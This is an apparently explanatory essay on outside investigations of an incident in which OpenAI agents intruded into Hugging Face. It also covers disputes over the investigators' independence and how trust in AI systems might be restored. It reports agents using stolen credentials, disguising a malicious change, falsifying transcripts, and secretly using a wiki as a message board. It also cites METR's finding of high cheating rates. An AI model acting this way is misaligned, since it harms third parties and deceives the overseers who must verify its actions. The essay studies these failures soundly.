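OpenAI first invited the outside investigators for two days, then brought them back twice. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received the agents' transcripts, including their chains of thought. But OpenAI had deactivated the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators could not run it. That also kept them from restarting it with different evidence, as Anthropic did when it studied its own incidents.

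The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also used to read the transcripts. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and given the change a harmless-looking description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed that problem but expect they missed others.

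### The dispute over independence

Critics argued online that nobody should call the investigation independent. OpenAI had limited the investigation's scope, could remove material from the report, and could decline to invite the investigators next time. One critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and companies to have a legal duty to cooperate after serious incidents.

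The investigators acknowledge some of this. Their work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried that a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in the future. They write that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

| Condition | In this investigation | A more independent arrangement |
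|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions | Investigators follow the evidence |
| Evidence | OpenAI supplied the data; the main model was unavailable | Investigators collect data and run every model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | A third party rules on disputed removals |
| Money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use | Funding from a source the company does not control |
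| Future access | OpenAI's choice | A legal right after serious incidents |

The agreement gave the investigators some protection by letting them describe its general terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report did not mention. They said it had not. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

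The investigators also tested whether the data they received was complete. OpenAI's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that it was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check gives readers who doubt OpenAI's selection of transcripts more reason to accept the report.

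The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first account of the agents' motive and revealed that agents had falsified transcripts. Neither finding was especially flattering to the company. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents, which the outside investigation examined. The critics are right about who held the power, but the investigation was still more informative than a company report alone.

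OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions another outside check, in which advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. This is useful, but readers cannot judge how thorough the check was from OpenAI's description alone.

### Invited and uninvited investigators

An outside evaluator with limited independence can still find something important. On 26 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR still reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. It cautioned that instructions can affect such rates, but the finding pointed to a tendency that mattered in the July intrusion.

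Confidentiality can hide much of the evidence behind an outside check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and share its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore knew that important evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement of it to accept the conclusions.

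Uninvited investigators have the opposite advantages and disadvantages. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the public internet for signs of unauthorised agents. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported their finding that in May OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a German-language programming site, as a message board and edited it over 15,000 times. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had not told the public. Fortune (2026) reported traces on other websites, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher.

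Von Arx and Byrd could investigate and publish without OpenAI's permission, and they found activity from a period that the invited investigators had agreed not to examine. But they could see only what the agents had left in public, and could not read OpenAI's logs to find out why the agents did it or who at the company knew.

The discovery of the wiki case is also a reason to give OpenAI's own disclosures less weight. Even if everything in the company's August report was accurate, the case is evidence that OpenAI was still not disclosing its failures promptly, though the detail in that report could have suggested that it was.

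### When a system has not earned trust

Most of these experiments treat higher trust as a success. Steinmetz and colleagues aim instead for calibrated trust, which may mean less trust. Webb and colleagues suggest that a "good enough" level of trust may be more realistic than full restoration, and safer because people can rely on a machine too much.

By this standard, restoring trust can be harmful. If an apology persuades Ruth to reconnect an assistant that still has the flaw that leaked her mail, the developer has regained her trust and she is worse off. The same apology could be useful if the flaw is gone. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to vary both whether the system is fixed and what its developer tells people, then check whether trust rises only when the system is fixed.

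A company that has damaged another organisation's servers owes it an apology, a full account of what happened and help with the costs, whether or not these should make anyone trust its agents again. Harland and colleagues say apologies have several purposes besides restoring trust, including comforting the person harmed and showing that the offender understands what was wrong.

Lasting distrust also has drawbacks. If a developer has fixed its assistant and outsiders have confirmed this, Ruth loses time by still avoiding it. But the evidence will seldom be that clear. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face as agents become more capable. Even an honest developer with a good fix may therefore be unable to promise that its agents will stay contained.

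A developer in that position can ask for less trust. It could give Ruth back an assistant that reads only newsletters, then let it draft replies for her to send, and add other permissions as evidence accumulates. If the software can send attachments only to addresses she has approved, she does not have to trust the model to recognise every malicious email.
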